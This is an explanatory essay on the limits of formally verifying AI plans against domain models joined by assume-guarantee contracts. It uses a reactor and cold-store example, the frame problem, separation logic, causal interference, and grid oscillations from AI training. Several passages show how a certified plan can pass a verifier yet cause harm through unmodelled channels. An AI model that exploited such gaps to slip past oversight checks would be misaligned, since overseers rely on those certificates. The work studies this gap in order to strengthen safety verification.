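# Side effects of AI plans through causal channels that contract interfaces leave out

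## Background: checking an AI's plan against domain models joined by contracts

A side effect of a plan is a change the plan causes that nobody asked for. Side effects become a formal question when a mathematical procedure checks an AI system's plans for the physical world before anyone carries them out. The procedure can only check a plan against models of domains such as a reactor, a power grid or a market. Engineers usually write these models separately and connect them through a short list of shared quantities, called interface variables. The check can find harm that travels through these variables, but a plan can pass and still do harm through something off the list, such as a by-product, a price or a change in how people behave. The open question is how much assurance a proof of safety gives when such undeclared channels may exist.

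### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general form of this checking with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs, such as plans, affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that the output meets the specification according to the model or, failing that, to bound the probability that it doesn't. It issues the result as a certificate that others can audit.

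If the verifier can establish from the world model that the plan meets the specification, nobody needs to know how the planner found the plan or be able to interpret the planner's workings. Confidence in the plan then depends entirely on the model, the specification and the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot do the same job. Their example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. That record supports a failure rate below about one in a million miles only while the test conditions persist. Those conditions may change, because human drivers could drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. A world model has to include some assumption about the other drivers, which people can then dispute.

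Definition 3.1 of the paper sets three criteria. The specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier should give a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. The world model should cover all "potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them. Over-approximating a quantity means replacing it with a set that contains every value it could take, so that a proof covers all of them.

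This demand is larger than the word "relevant" suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues do not ask for a complete model of the world, and they say the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting. For example, a model for certifying a medicine store can leave out the colour of the walls. But to know that an effect is irrelevant, one has to know that it has no influence, direct or indirect, on anything in the specification. This requires knowledge of cause and effect in the world at large, which the world model was supposed to supply.

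Some people object that the world is too complicated to model well enough for this kind of checking. The paper gives several replies. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan with a proof of safety is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent when ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand. But somebody has to supply ε, and an effect that nobody has thought of has no known error rate. Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but it would show only that the planner can have such a model. The verifier uses a different model, which may lack things the planner has learned. The reply that seems hardest to dispute is that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs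 about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

### Why the world model comes in pieces

No single team could write one model of a chemical works, the grid that powers it, the lorries that serve it and the markets it sells into, because the model would be too large. Four separate models with a thousand states each have four thousand states in total, but one model of every combination of those states would have a trillion.

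The domains also use different mathematics. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that funds work on this architecture. In version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she lists differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and hybrid automata among the modelling languages already in use. Real systems span more than one of these, and she argues that hard-coding any single one would limit too early what people can model.

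Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by rigour. Their scale runs from no model at Level 0, through trained black-box simulators at Level 1, to models formally proven to soundly abstract the laws of physics at Level 4 and specifications that hold in every possible world at Level 5. Models of human behaviour will not reach the top of this scale, so the paper allows one system to mix levels, with strong models of the sensors and weaker ones of the social surroundings. For people, it suggests nondeterministic models, which specify a set of things a person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to prove the plan safe for each of those actions.

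Once the model is split into components, the proof can be split too. Verification engineers call this compositional reasoning. They break the top-level claim into smaller claims about the components, prove those separately, and use contracts at the interfaces to combine the results.

### Contracts

For example, a site might have a chemical reactor and a cold store for medicines, with an AI planner setting the reactor's load. One team has modelled the reactor and another the cold store, and each has published a contract for its building.

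| Domain model | Declared inputs | Declared output | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | load, feed | reactor temperature | feed within limits | reactor temperature below 90 °C |
| Cold store | electric power | store temperature | at least 100 kW | store temperature below 8 °C |

The safety specification asks that both temperatures stay below these limits for as long as the plan runs.

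*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software tool for computing with contracts, gives the standard definitions. A behaviour is one complete assignment of values to a fixed list of variables, over time if need be. A component M is the set of behaviours that it allows. A property such as "the reactor stays below 90 °C" is also a set of behaviours, and M has the property if M is a subset of that set. When two components run together, only the behaviours that both allow remain, so their composition is the intersection M₁ ∩ M₂.

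A contract is a pair of properties (A, G), where A is what the component assumes of its environment and G is what it guarantees in return. A component M satisfies the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

Every behaviour of the component that fits the assumption must also fit the guarantee. When the assumption fails, the contract doesn't restrict the component. For example, if the store gets 60 kW, it may warm up without breaking its contract. The condition is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside A. We write Ĝ for G ∪ ¬A.

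One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Formally, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when A′ ⊆ A and Ĝ ⊆ Ĝ′. For example, the contract of a better-insulated store that needs only 80 kW and stays below 6 °C refines the one in the table, so engineers can replace the old store with the new one without redoing any proof that relied on the old contract.

Pacti also restricts which variables a contract can use, which matters a good deal for side effects. Each contract lists its input and output variables. Its assumption may use only the inputs, and its guarantee may use only the inputs and outputs. A contract can therefore describe how its component interacts with the rest of the world only in terms of the listed variables.

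Two contracts C₁ = (A₁, G₁) and C₂ = (A₂, G₂) compose into a third:

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ( (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(Ĝ₁ ∩ Ĝ₂), Ĝ₁ ∩ Ĝ₂ ).

The combined guarantee, on the right, is that each component meets its own guarantee whenever its own assumption holds. The combined assumption holds if both components' assumptions hold or if one of the components has violated its guarantee. The formula includes the second case because one component may supply what the other needs.

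Suppose the site adds a contract for its electrical supply, which guarantees the store 120 kW whenever the grid connection is live. The store assumes at least 100 kW. If the grid is live and the store gets at least 100 kW, both assumptions hold. If the store gets less, the supply has violated its guarantee, so the extra term applies. The composed assumption holds in both cases, so the composed contract needs to assume only that the grid is live and can omit the variable "power". Pacti automates this step for linear inequalities, using the supplier's guarantee to rewrite the consumer's assumption until no internal variable remains. It may return a stricter assumption or a looser guarantee than the exact formula, which is less precise but still valid.

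### The soundness theorem and the proof for the site

Contracts earn their keep through one theorem. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, proved it in Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. Suppose that each component satisfies its own contract and that the environment meets the composed assumption. Then the joined components satisfy the composed contract, and each component's own assumption holds in the surroundings it actually gets, which include the other component. In symbols, with E for the environment and A₁₂ for the composed assumption:

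if M₁ ∩ A₁ ⊆ G₁, M₂ ∩ A₂ ⊆ G₂ and E ⊆ A₁₂,

then M₁ ∩ M₂ satisfies C₁ ∥ C₂, E ∩ M₂ ⊆ A₁ and E ∩ M₁ ⊆ A₂.

The argument is short. Since M₁ lies in Ĝ₁ and M₂ lies in Ĝ₂, their intersection lies in Ĝ₁ ∩ Ĝ₂, which is the composed guarantee. Next, take any behaviour in E ∩ M₂. It lies in A₁₂, so either it fits both assumptions, and then A₁ holds, or it falls outside Ĝ₁ or Ĝ₂. It cannot fall outside Ĝ₂, because M₂ satisfies its contract. If it falls outside Ĝ₁, it fits A₁ and violates G₁, so A₁ holds in that case as well. The same steps with the components swapped give the last claim. Together the claims yield the form that a verifier uses:

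M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ E ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂.

Two contracts rarely cover the same variables. For example, the store's contract omits the reactor's temperature. Kastenbaum and colleagues extend each contract to cover the variables of both and leave the added variables unconstrained, so the extended store contract allows any reactor temperature. For these extended contracts, they proved only that the joined components satisfy the composed contract, and they left a fuller correctness theorem open.

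The proof for the site now takes a few lines. The reactor team shows that its model M_R keeps the temperature below 90 °C whenever the feed is within limits: M_R ∩ A_R ⊆ G_R. The store team shows that its model M_S keeps the medicines below 8 °C on 100 kW or more: M_S ∩ A_S ⊆ G_S. The environment E supplies feed within limits and at least 100 kW to the store, so E ⊆ A_R ∩ A_S, and the composed assumption holds. By the theorem,

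M_R ∩ M_S ∩ E ⊆ G_R ∩ G_S.

The right-hand side is exactly the safety specification. The verifier issues its certificate without combining the two models, which is the purpose of composed verification.

The proof hardly depends on the plan. A plan fixes the reactor's load, which only removes behaviours from the set on the left, and any subset of a safe set is safe. The certificate therefore covers every load in the range for which the reactor team proved its contract, so a planner can run the reactor at the top of that range and stay certified. The proof would also be the same if the two buildings shared a cooling loop, because neither contract includes one.

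### The state of the work in 2026

Tools for computing with contracts still lag behind the theory. Until recently, they could compute a composed contract over the interface variables only for some logics that have no notion of time. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extended the Pacti tool to a class of temporal conditions: what holds at the start, what always holds, and what keeps recurring. They tried it on an emergency-braking system with three contracts. A supervisor issues speed commands, the vehicle follows them to within half a metre per second, and a predictor computes the clearance to the obstacle ahead. The procedure eliminates the command, the driving modes and the speed, and leaves a contract about the obstacle's distance, two traffic warnings and the predicted clearance. Its results are sound, though not always as tight as exact ones.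 The example, with three components in a single vehicle, is also simpler than a chemical works connected to a grid and a market.

ARIA's £59m effort is the larger one, and it has changed course. ARIA first planned three strands of work around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The first strand would build a language and a platform for formal world models and proof certificates. The second would cover machine learning, including using frontier AI to help domain experts model complicated real systems, and ARIA meant to give a single organisation £18m for it. The third would try the results in safety-critical settings, such as energy networks and clinical trials.

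The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists the machine-learning strand as cancelled. Ammann writes that the £18m moved to tooling because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected in the original thesis. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and that the programme turned instead towards making society more resilient. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

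The programme's modelling work aims to create a "common substrate" for compositional modelling, a single formal language in which people can express and combine the languages of particular fields. Ammann wants it to handle continuous and finite state spaces, deterministic and random dynamics, and uncertainty with or without probabilities attached. The hope is to build it on category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents Petri nets, circuits and hybrid automata as diagrams of objects and the relations between them. She compares the most ambitious form of the project to Codd's 1970 relational model, on which SQL databases are based.

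A substrate like that would make domain models much easier to join, but it would not settle which variables the joined models should declare, and Ammann does not claim that it would. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of the programme is to develop ways for human reviewers to find hidden assumptions.

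The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, has one track for teams that build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs and another for a red team that attacks them. According to the main page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight cybersecurity projects have since received a total of £22m. ARIA dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software acts on machinery, but the first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end. The programme still supports some work close to the reactor and the cold store. In the SAILS project, the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

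Ammann's proposal to start with software has a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Cyber-physical systems would follow as the tools mature, and her list of possible domains includes industrial process control, energy dispatch and drug supply chains. However, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware they run on.

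## What counts as an undeclared channel

### The shared cooling loop

The reactor and the cold store share a cooling loop that neither contract includes. Pumps draw in water at 20 °C and push 50 kg through the loop every second. The water absorbs the reactor's waste heat, then flows to the store, where the chiller uses it to carry away heat from the cold rooms. The store team set the water temperature in its model to a constant 20 °C, the temperature at the intake.

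Warming a kilogram of water by one kelvin takes 4,186 joules. A reactor load that gives off Q watts of waste heat therefore warms the water by

ΔT = Q / (50 × 4186) kelvin.

A load of 2 MW warms the water by 2,000,000 / 209,300 ≈ 9.6 K, so it reaches the store at 29.6 °C. The chiller can keep the store cold enough only if the water is no warmer than 25 °C. This allows 5 K of warming, or a load of 5 × 209,300 W ≈ 1.05 MW. At higher loads the store warms past 8 °C and the medicines spoil, even if the store receives all the power its contract specifies.

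Nobody had seen this happen, because the operators had always run the reactor between 0.5 and 1 MW. At those loads the water reached the store at 22.4 to 24.8 °C and the chiller kept up, so every past reading of the store's temperature fitted a model in which the water arrives at 20 °C. But the reactor team proved its contract for loads up to 2 MW, so the certificate also covers a plan that runs the reactor at 2 MW.

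The theorem behind the certificate is still true of the models, but it applies to the buildings only if each model allows everything its building can do. Dalrymple and colleagues make this condition precise and call it sound abstraction. Given a relation that matches the states of a detailed system to the states of a simplified model, the model is sound, roughly, if it has a matching step for every step the system can take. The real store can warm past 8 °C while drawing 100 kW. Its model does not allow this, so it is not a sound abstraction of the store.

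### The definition

Picture a graph whose nodes are quantities in the world, with an arrow from X to Y if changing X, while everything else in the graph stays fixed, would change Y. Some of these quantities are declared, meaning that at least one contract lists them as an input or an output. The rest are hidden variables. An undeclared channel is a path along the arrows from one of the plan's actions to a safety-relevant quantity that runs through at least one hidden variable. At the site, the path is

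load → water temperature → store temperature.

The contracts list the load and the store temperature, but not the water temperature.

Without a qualification, this definition would cover almost everything. Electric power also affects the store's temperature through quantities that no contract lists, such as the speed of the chiller's compressor. That is harmless, because the store's model already accounts for how power affects the temperature. The graph therefore leaves out a hidden variable if some component's model covers every effect that passes through it. In this case, a single arrow from power to store temperature replaces the compressor speed. The water temperature has to stay in the graph, because neither model covers the heat that passes through the water.

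"Safety-relevant" here means relevant to whatever the specification is meant to protect, whether or not the specification mentions it. A channel is only a route, so it can exist without causing harm, as the same path did at 1 MW.

### Three forms

The simplest undeclared channel is a hidden variable between two declared ones. Suppose running the reactor harder throws up more dust from the feed, and the dust settles on the store's outdoor equipment and makes the chiller less effective. The reactor's load and the store's temperature are both declared, but no model includes the dust.

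A frozen constant is a quantity that a model treats as fixed although the plan can change it, such as the 20 °C in the store's model. The forms can overlap. In the cooling loop, the water temperature lies between two declared variables and is also a constant in one of the models. A reviewer who reads the store's model will see the 20 °C and can ask whether a plan could change it, but nothing in either model would lead a reviewer to the dust.

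In the remaining form, the path ends in a harmed quantity that no model contains. Suppose the loop empties into a river and the warmer water kills fish. Every certified statement may still be true of the real buildings, with the reactor below 90 °C and the store, if it has a better chiller, below 8 °C. Nobody could have excluded the harm to the fish by writing a stricter specification, because the world model has no term for the river. Someone has to notice the river before the specification or the world model can be corrected.

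### Faults that look similar

Three other faults can spoil the medicines after a successful proof, but they require different repairs than an undeclared channel does.

| Fault | Example at the cold store | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | The chiller has aged and needs 120 kW, where the model has 100 kW | Correct the relation between power and temperature |
| Violated assumption | The store gets only 60 kW | Restore the power or stop the plan |
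| Gap in the specification | The store cools to −5 °C and some vaccines freeze | Add a lower temperature limit |
| Undeclared channel | The reactor warms the chiller's water | Add the water temperature and the reactor's effect on it |

Wrong dynamics are the hardest to tell from an undeclared channel, because the model predicts the wrong store temperature in both cases. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether any relation between the component's declared inputs and its output would be correct. Engineers can find such a relation for the aged chiller by varying the power and reading the thermometer. None exists for the shared loop, because 100 kW keeps the store cold at one reactor load but not at another. A model that allowed both outcomes would be sound, but nobody could use it to prove that the store stays below 8 °C.

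Whether a physical event counts as a violated assumption or acts through an undeclared channel depends on what the team wrote in its contract. If the store gets 60 kW instead of the 100 kW its contract assumes, a meter can detect the violation. When the reactor runs at 2 MW, the cooling water is warm, but the store still gets its 100 kW and every declared assumption holds. If the store team had written "cooling water at most 25 °C" into its contract, the same warm water would have violated an assumption, and the composed proof would have needed someone to guarantee the water temperature.

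A specification can have a gap even when the model includes every relevant variable. For example, a specification might require a medicine store to stay below 8 °C, as a proxy for the medicines still working. If the model correctly predicts that the store will reach −5 °C, the specification doesn't forbid it. Dalrymple and colleagues treat this as a separate difficulty that comes from using measurable proxies for things like harm.

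### Hard cases

Suppose the interface includes the water temperature only as a daily average, which the store's contract assumes is at most 25 °C. A plan runs the reactor at 2 MW for six hours and at 0.5 MW for the other eighteen. The average load is 0.875 MW and the average water temperature is 24.2 °C, so the assumption holds, but for six hours the water arrives at 29.6 °C. This counts as an undeclared channel because the hour-by-hour temperature is a different variable from its average and no contract lists it. The average might be enough for a heavily insulated store that takes days to warm up. In general, a summary is an adequate interface variable only if histories with the same summary affect safety in the same way.

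Next, suppose the store team knew that the reactor warms the loop, but left this out because a few kelvin made no difference to the chiller. The channel was known but still undeclared. The team's judgement was correct for every load the reactor had ever run at. The physics of the loop did not change when the plan arrived, since each megawatt adds about 4.8 K at any load. But the plan went outside the range in which the warming was negligible, and the model does not record that range.

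Medical statisticians make the same kind of judgement. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper about surrogate endpoints in clinical trials, considers the usual assumption that one subject's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. This is questionable for an infectious disease, but the paper finds it defensible if the trial enrols a small fraction of the people at risk. A campaign that vaccinated most of a town would be far from meeting that condition, even with the same vaccine and disease.

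The third case is a declared variable with a missing arrow. The store's contract now lists the current water temperature as an input and assumes at most 25 °C, and a separate model of the water supply guarantees a constant 20 °C. Every quantity on the original path is declared, yet the proof still goes through, because nothing connects the reactor's load to the water. On a graph with only those three nodes, there would be no hidden variable and so no undeclared channel. But the load has to affect the water through something, namely the heat that the reactor gives off into the loop. No model covers that heat, so it stays in the graph:

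load → heat into the loop → water temperature → store temperature.

By this reading, the case counts as an undeclared channel. It is close to wrong dynamics, because the supply model's guarantee is false, but no other constant would make the guarantee correct at every load, so the model needs an input it doesn't have. A missing arrow should be easier to find than a missing variable, because people can change the load and watch a thermometer that is already there.

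### The frame assumption

The store's model depends on the reactor not changing the water temperature, although nobody on the site ever wrote that down. This is an instance of the frame assumption, that anything an action's description does not mention stays the same. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on this assumption since John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969.

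The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the frame problem with two rules. After you paint an object a colour, it has that colour, and after you move it to a place, it is in that place. If you paint a red object blue and then move it into the garden, classical logic lets you conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. You can add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms, or close to 100,000 for a model with 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

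Researchers wanted a general default instead, the common sense law of inertia, under which an action doesn't change a property unless there is evidence that it does. This was hard to formalise because classical logic can't express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, moving an object doesn't normally change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. Several good formalisations now exist, and the encyclopedia entry calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". But they only solve the problem of stating the default concisely, so if nobody has supplied evidence that the reactor warms the water, the law of inertia gives a water temperature of 20 °C.

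Contracts contain the assumption in a slightly different form. In the composed proof, the store's contract has to hold for any reactor temperature. This is cautious for the proof, but it is a strong claim about the real store, which would have to stay cold on 100 kW whatever the reactor does.

### Indirect effects and the ramification problem

Effects that follow from other effects raise another difficulty, called the ramification problem. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, gives the example of someone flipping a switch. The light goes out, a person in the dark room walks into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm. No one would want to include all of these effects in the description of "flip the switch".

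Listing indirect effects by hand also quickly becomes impractical. If one switch is part of n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb, a complete list needs a separate rule for every combination of switch positions, which is 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules, or 2,048 for ten circuits.

The general laws of a domain aren't enough to determine an action's indirect effects. Thielscher shows this with a circuit in which a light is on exactly when two switches are both closed. If only the second switch is closed and you then close the first, something else must change for the law to hold. We expect the light to come on, but the law would also be satisfied if the light stayed off and the second switch sprang open, because a statement of logic like this one doesn't specify the direction of cause and effect.

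His solution adds the direction. It first computes the direct effect of the action and leaves everything else unchanged. It then applies causal rules to this provisional state, such as "closing switch 1 causes the light to come on if switch 2 is closed", one at a time, until the state satisfies the laws again. A procedure can generate these rules from the laws and information about which quantities may influence which others.

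This procedure would work well for the site if the water temperature were in the model. From "load warms water" and "warm water defeats the chiller", it would derive that a high load spoils the medicines, even though nobody had listed that as an effect of the load. But Thielscher's definitions start from a fixed, finite set of quantities, and whoever builds the model has to supply the influence information. Solving the ramification problem therefore gives only the consequences of the variables and influences in the model, while an undeclared channel involves a variable or influence that the model leaves out.

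Philosophers have taken this side of the frame problem more seriously than most AI researchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard, updates its records of the cup and the cupboard, and leaves its other records alone. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon's location is now wrong. It is hard to see how the robot could ever establish that it had revised every record that needed revising. Considering only what is relevant doesn't help much, because relevance depends on the situation, and Jerry Fodor argued that in principle anything could turn out to be relevant.

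Fodor also attacked the idea that most things stay the same when someone acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so that switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. This deliberately silly example shows that "most properties don't change" is true only for a suitable choice of properties, and he asked what principle could justify the choice. Listing interface variables involves the same kind of choice. Engineers can defend their choice by pointing to experience, which for the cooling loop covered loads of up to 1 MW.

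### Where non-interference has a proof

Computer scientists ran into a close relative of the problem in computer memory, and there they found a way to prove that a command leaves other things alone. They write {p} c {q} for the claim that if p is true before command c runs, then c runs without a memory fault and q is true afterwards if it finishes. To use such a claim inside a large program, one needs to know that facts about the rest of memory survive. An older rule, the rule of constancy, let programmers add any fact r whose variables c does not modify:

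from {p} c {q}, infer {p and r} c {q and r}.

Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, shows how the rule of constancy fails. Let c write 4 into the memory cell at address x, and let r be the fact that the cell at address y contains 3. If x and y are the same address, c makes r false, even though by the rule r should still hold because c doesn't mention y. The cooling loop has the same structure, because the reactor's outlet water and the store's supply water are the same water under two names.

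Separation logic repairs the rule with a new connective. The statement p ∗ r means that memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, one of which satisfies p and the other r. The frame rule then reads

from {p} c {q}, infer {p ∗ r} c {q ∗ r},

again provided that c modifies no variable in r. The proof is worth following. Suppose p ∗ r holds, and call the two parts of memory h₀ and h₁. By {p} c {q}, the command runs without a fault when it has only h₀. In this programming language, any command that tries to use a cell it doesn't have causes a fault. So c never uses a cell of h₁, which means that h₁ is the same afterwards and r is still true.

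In a later review, *Separation Logic*, O'Hearn (2019) explains that the rule is named after the frame problem. The rule lets people verify each piece of code by looking only at its "footprint", the cells it uses. Facebook's program analyser Infer builds on separation logic, and O'Hearn reports that it was catching thousands of bugs a month.

The frame rule depends on two things that a chemical works lacks. First, a program that reaches outside its footprint faults and stops, at least in the mathematical description of the language, whereas a reactor that heats water outside its contract keeps running. Second, the language definition supplies a complete list of cells, so "no cell in common" has an exact meaning. Engineers can make sure that two buildings share no cooling loop, but this closes only one channel, and there is no inventory of everything else the buildings might share.

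Even in software, the guarantee holds only while outside code can't reach a module's private data. *Dynamic Boundaries* (Naumann and Banerjee, 2010) gives the example of a module that stores a set of numbers as a list without duplicates. Its "remove" operation deletes only the first copy it finds, which is enough if there are no duplicates. The interface omits this condition because outside code is not supposed to be able to affect it. But if outside code gets a reference into the list, it can overwrite a 2 with a second 1. A call to remove 1 then leaves a 1 behind, even though the module's proof contains no mistake.

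The 20 °C in the store's model plays the same role as the private fact, because the store team relied on it and no one else had to preserve it. Naumann and Banerjee propose putting the boundary into the interface, as an explicit description of the memory on which the private fact depends. Users of the module then have the extra work of proving that they don't write to that memory, and the module's developers have to know what their private fact depends on.

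### The same assumption in causal inference

Statisticians who estimate treatment effects also have to assume no interference, which means that each unit's potential outcomes depend only on its own treatment. A unit might be a patient, and its potential outcome Y(a) is the outcome it would have under treatment a. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of three frameworks for causal questions, gives vaccination as a standard example of a violation, since your chance of infection may depend on whether your neighbours are vaccinated.

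If the no-interference assumption fails, the notation has to change. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding and infant weight. How one baby is fed normally doesn't affect another baby's weight, but in crowded conditions it might, because babies who are not breastfed may have weaker immune systems and pass on infections. Each infant's potential outcomes then have to be defined by how every infant in the household is fed, so with n infants and yes-or-no treatments, each infant has 2ⁿ potential outcomes instead of two. For the cold store, T(power) becomes T(power, load). A contract that lists power as the store's only input assumes no interference from any other component on the site.

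*Causal message-passing for experiments with unknown and general network interference* describes one weaker assumption, that a unit's outcome depends only on the treatments of its neighbours in a network. Much of the work that uses this assumption requires at least partial knowledge of the network. Someone who drew the site's network from its contracts would connect the store to its electricity supply but not to the reactor. Other researchers have developed tests for interference and estimators for unknown networks.

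Hidden variables can also mislead as common causes. Suppose the operators tend to reduce the reactor's load in hot weather, when the store is harder to keep cold anyway. In the records, lower loads then go with a warmer store, so the reactor looks harmless or even helpful. The weather can conceal an undeclared channel, but it isn't one itself, because the plan doesn't act through it. To rule out such cases, statisticians assume "no unmeasured confounding", which means that among units with the same measured characteristics, treatment is as good as random.

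Interference and hidden confounding are closely related. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Causal Inference Under Interference* (2025) shows that ignoring interference can be treated as leaving out some of the causes of treatment, which is the more familiar mistake. Handling both at once is still difficult. According to *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding* (2026), no earlier framework offered guarantees for data that combine interference across a network, dependence over time and hidden confounders. The paper provides them under its own model. A plant whose buildings share equipment, run continuously and respond to the weather would have all three.

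Better methods of this kind would still not have saved the medicines. The standard formula for an average effect also requires positivity, which *Causal Inference* describes as the condition that every level of treatment is possible for every kind of unit. No one had ever run the reactor above 1 MW, so the site's records contain no data about 2 MW for a statistician to adjust. Someone has to know about the loop and the chiller's limit to predict what would happen at 2 MW.

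## Physical channels: shared resources, heat and chemical by-products

Suppose the reactor and the cold store share a maintenance crew as well as cooling water. From the crew's records, the store team has calculated that a broken chiller is running again after 2.5 hours on average, and it uses that figure in its model. The figure is correct for the crew's past workload, but a plan for the reactor can make the crew busier and so delay chiller repairs.

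### Queues for a shared resource

Say that faults occur at random, that a repair takes S hours on average, and that the crew handles one fault at a time in the order they come in. Write ρ for the crew's utilisation, the fraction of time that it is working, and T for the mean time from a fault to the end of its repair. A new fault waits for the faults ahead of it, N on average, and then for its own repair, so T = S + N × S. By Little's law, a general result about queues, N = λT, where λ is the number of faults per hour. Since ρ = λS, this gives

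T = S + ρT, and therefore T = S / (1 − ρ).

If a repair takes one hour on average, a crew that is busy 60 per cent of the time has the chiller running again after an average of 2.5 hours, while a crew that is busy 95 per cent of the time takes 20 hours. If the medicines last twelve hours without cooling, the chance that the chiller stays down for longer than that is e^(−12(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the fraction of time the crew is busy.

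| Crew's utilisation | Mean time until the chiller runs again | Chance of more than 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 hours | 0.8% |
| 80% | 5 hours | 9% |
| 90% | 10 hours | 30% |
| 95% | 20 hours | 55% |

One more percentage point of work adds about four minutes to the store's mean repair time when the crew is 60 per cent busy, and five hours when the crew is 95 per cent busy. Two plans that are tolerable separately can therefore do serious harm together. If the crew is 60 per cent busy and each plan would add 17.5 points, either plan alone raises the mean repair time to 4.4 hours, but both together raise it to 20 hours.

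Neither building's contract lists the crew's utilisation, because the crew belongs to neither. The store's model therefore treats the repair time as a constant, like the cooling water's temperature of 20 °C.

The formula is a simplification. It gives a long-run average, so a plan that lasts a day would not build up the full queue. It also assumes that repair times vary a lot. If every repair took exactly an hour, the wait before the crew starts work would be half as long, though it would still grow with 1/(1 − ρ). A sensible crew would also repair the medicine chiller first, which protects the medicines but makes every other job wait longer.

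Network bandwidth behaves in much the same way, since data packets queue for a link. Electricity has no queue, and a change in one user's demand alters the voltage and frequency for everyone else nearby within seconds or less.

### Power swings from AI training

Power-grid engineers commonly model a large data centre as a demand that is constant or changes slowly. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in their review, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, that this model is inadequate for AI. Computing researchers study speed, cooling and efficiency, often without modelling the limits of the grid that supplies the data centres.

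Power demand swings during large training runs because tens of thousands of chips work on one job in step, alternating between computing and exchanging results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chips need much less power while exchanging. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) shows the same pattern in a small run, where the recorded demand of eight servers training a Llama model follows a square wave, with regular drops on all eight at once.

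Mughees and colleagues estimate that, at full scale, power draw falls from nearly full power to 20–25 per cent of that level within seconds and recovers just as fast. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, has warned that a large data centre may cut its demand by 300 MW in moments and then restore it, according to the E&E News article *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. Sites of 2 GW are already partly in operation, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

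What a swing does to the grid depends on its timing as well as its size. Generators in distant regions can swing against each other, a little like weights joined by springs, and each such pattern, or mode, has a natural frequency. For a simple mode, repeated pushes produce a motion that is

1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

times what a steady push of the same strength would produce. Here r is the frequency of the pushes divided by the natural frequency, and ζ measures how strongly the system damps the motion. With ζ = 0.05, the factor is 1.3 when r is one half and 10 when r is 1.

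Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled training runs as swings with a dominant frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second and an average drop of 30 per cent in each cycle. That range overlaps with the modes between regions, which lie between about 0.1 and 1 cycle per second. The frequency of a particular run depends on things like the model's architecture and the batch size, meaning how much data the chips process before they exchange results. So a planner that changes the batch size to finish training sooner could move the swings onto a natural frequency of the grid:

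batch size → frequency of the power swings → grid oscillation.

The site's average power can stay the same while its power draw varies. A contract that lists only average megawatts omits this variation, just as a daily average omits changes in water temperature during the day.

Ko and Zhu ran simulations on standard test models of the western and northeastern North American grids. Oscillations could become stronger when the swings kept to a narrower range of frequencies, when single sites were larger, and when the sites were more dispersed. The last result seems to conflict with *From Barrier to Bridge*, which argues that spreading the same chips over hundreds of sites would let their swings partly cancel. The two can both be true, because swings from independent jobs average out, but a site's location also determines which of the grid's oscillation modes it can excite, so more locations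 can mean more modes. A contract for one site could not determine the combined effect, which depends on where the other sites are and what they are running.

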